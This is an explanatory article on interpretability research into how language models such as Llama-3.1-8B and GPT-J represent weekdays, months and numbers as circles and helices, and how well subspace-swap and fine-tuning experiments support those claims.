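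To test the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle within the first five principal components. They then moved the point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts, which removed any other trace of the original day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole vector. It usually had more effect than swapping only the five components, but the comparison was uneven because the five-component swap left the rest of the original vector in place.

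They also moved the point off the circle, to distances from the center between zero and twice the radius. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

The experiments show that the circle can supply the day or month that the model uses in its answer, but not that the model computes the answer by moving around the circle. A model that converted Monday to 1 and added 2 would respond to the swap in the same way.

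#### Between the dots

A circle drawn through the dots for the seven days also suggests that the points between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the vector the same distance along a direction that separates "late" from "early", and lies outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

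The small shifts along the circle aren't specific to time either, since phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved a vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the arcs between them come from the curve that researchers fit through the dots.

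Moving the vector at layer 28, close to the output, gave much smoother changes, which helps explain why earlier researchers thought the ring was continuous. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested a more detailed shape. They propose that three language models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 7, 17 and 27 share one position on the circle with period 10. In their formula, the vector for a number a is a weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a line makes a helix.

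To test the fit, they ran the model on one addition problem and replaced the vector for its first number with the fitted vector for a different number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose, and took the layer with the largest effect:

| Replacement vector | a + b | Integer part of a ÷ 5 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
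| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix did better than the nine directions with the most variance, another case where a direction's variance is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any data. But the circles alone did nearly as well as the full helix, so the line adds little. The nine directions did better than the helix on three of the six tasks, including the two divisions and multiplications above, so the vectors probably contain other structure that those tasks use.

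Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the models add two numbers, a and b, by combining angles, as if turning a clock hand by a and then by b. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. The models might combine the angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation. Their interventions therefore support the claim that the models represent numbers as a helix when adding, but do not establish how the models compute the sum.

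#### Months use ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses similar circles for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Transferring it in the opposite direction made the model answer with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never with a month.

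Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months at the token for the month. But at the last token, where the model works out the answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs at layer 18. The circle of months would therefore have been a misleading guide to how this model does the arithmetic. This doesn't contradict the swaps by Engels and colleagues, because they studied other models and changed the starting month, and the starting month matters under either method.

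### When a swap works through an unused route

The earlier objection by Makelov and colleagues, that a swap can change the output through a dormant route, applies to many of these tests. They found that this can also happen in subspaces with more dimensions, so it could happen with a swap within six dimensions. Removing the subspace doesn't rule it out either. In the earlier two-unit example, where only the second unit affects the output, removing the diagonal part of (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second unit from 0 to −0.5.

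The published reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues is partly about what should count as an illusion. For someone running a test, how they chose the subspace matters more.

The risk is greatest when someone trains the subspace to change the output, because training may find a dormant route. A subspace built from average vectors is safer. In the two-unit example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference lies along the first unit. Swapping along that direction leaves the second unit at 0 and correctly has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues used average vectors to choose their six dimensions, and also ran the test with the full average vectors.

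Feucht and colleagues trained their subspaces to change the output, so the objection applies more strongly to their swaps. But they also set just 28 individual units in the layer-18 MLP to zero, which cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. A dormant route is unlikely to explain this drop, because the test switches off activity that is normally present.

Another useful check is to compare the subspace swap with a swap of the whole vector. In the two-unit example, swapping the whole vector has no effect, which shows that the subspace swap changed the output through an artificial route. The check can miss this problem if a third unit carries the feature, because then both swaps change the output.

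### Training a model toward the plotted shape

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues from Goodfire and several universities tested whether making a plotted shape more regular would make the model better at its task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by training a small set of added weights while keeping the original weights fixed.

For questions about months, they used the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 at layer 18. Training moved the average vector for each starting month, and for each number of months to add, towards its ideal place on each circle. The training never used the correct answers. June is month 6, so "four months after June" has a sum of 10. The training questions had sums up to 24, and the test questions had sums up to 96.

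For line breaking, they trained the layer-5 vectors towards an ideal helix for the character count. The error is the average number of characters by which the model's first line break misses the correct width:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Month questions correct | Line-breaking error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Training only towards the ideal shape | 73.3% | 7.3 |
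| The same training in a random subspace | 28.4% | 10.6 |
| Original with the sharpened shape patched in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

Training towards the shape worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the month questions. The small lead in the table isn't meaningful, because the table compares the methods at the best settings Todd and colleagues found for each. When they chose the settings using only questions with sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. The controls show that the directions and the arrangement both matter for this task. Training in a random subspace made the model worse, and assigning the values to the wrong places on the circles reduced its accuracy to 10.2%.

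The last row is the most surprising. Both kinds of fine-tuning improved the model and made the circles more regular. But when Todd and colleagues copied the circles' coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, about as much as when they patched a random subspace of the same size. So a shape that becomes more regular as a model improves doesn't necessarily explain the improvement, even if training towards that shape caused it.

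Most of the improvement came from changes in other directions. Todd and colleagues found the 16 directions along which the original and fine-tuned vectors differed most at layer 18. Copying only the coordinates along these directions from the model trained on the shape raised the original's accuracy to 68.9%. These coordinates mainly encoded the sum, which the training had never targeted. Accuracy was still 60.5% when the copied coordinates were replaced with their average for each sum.

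Patching the circles may have failed because it came too late. The circles represent the two numbers to be added, but the model has already computed the sum by the end of layer 18, where the patch was applied. During training, the added weights were in layer 4, so any correction could reach the addition step. If so, the circles would be part of a correct explanation of the task but would not explain the answer on their own.

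The helix explains less about line breaking. Training the model so that a simple linear probe could read the correct count, without any helix, reduced the error to 7.9, close to the 7.3 reached with the helix. Even training in a random subspace gave nearly half the helix's improvement.

The model seems to make little use of the directions that Todd and colleagues' probes use to define the helix. Removing those directions had little effect at line widths up to 150, the range used in training. Removing the first three principal components of the average vectors instead raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. But training towards an ideal helix in those components left the error at 13.2, almost the same as in the original model.
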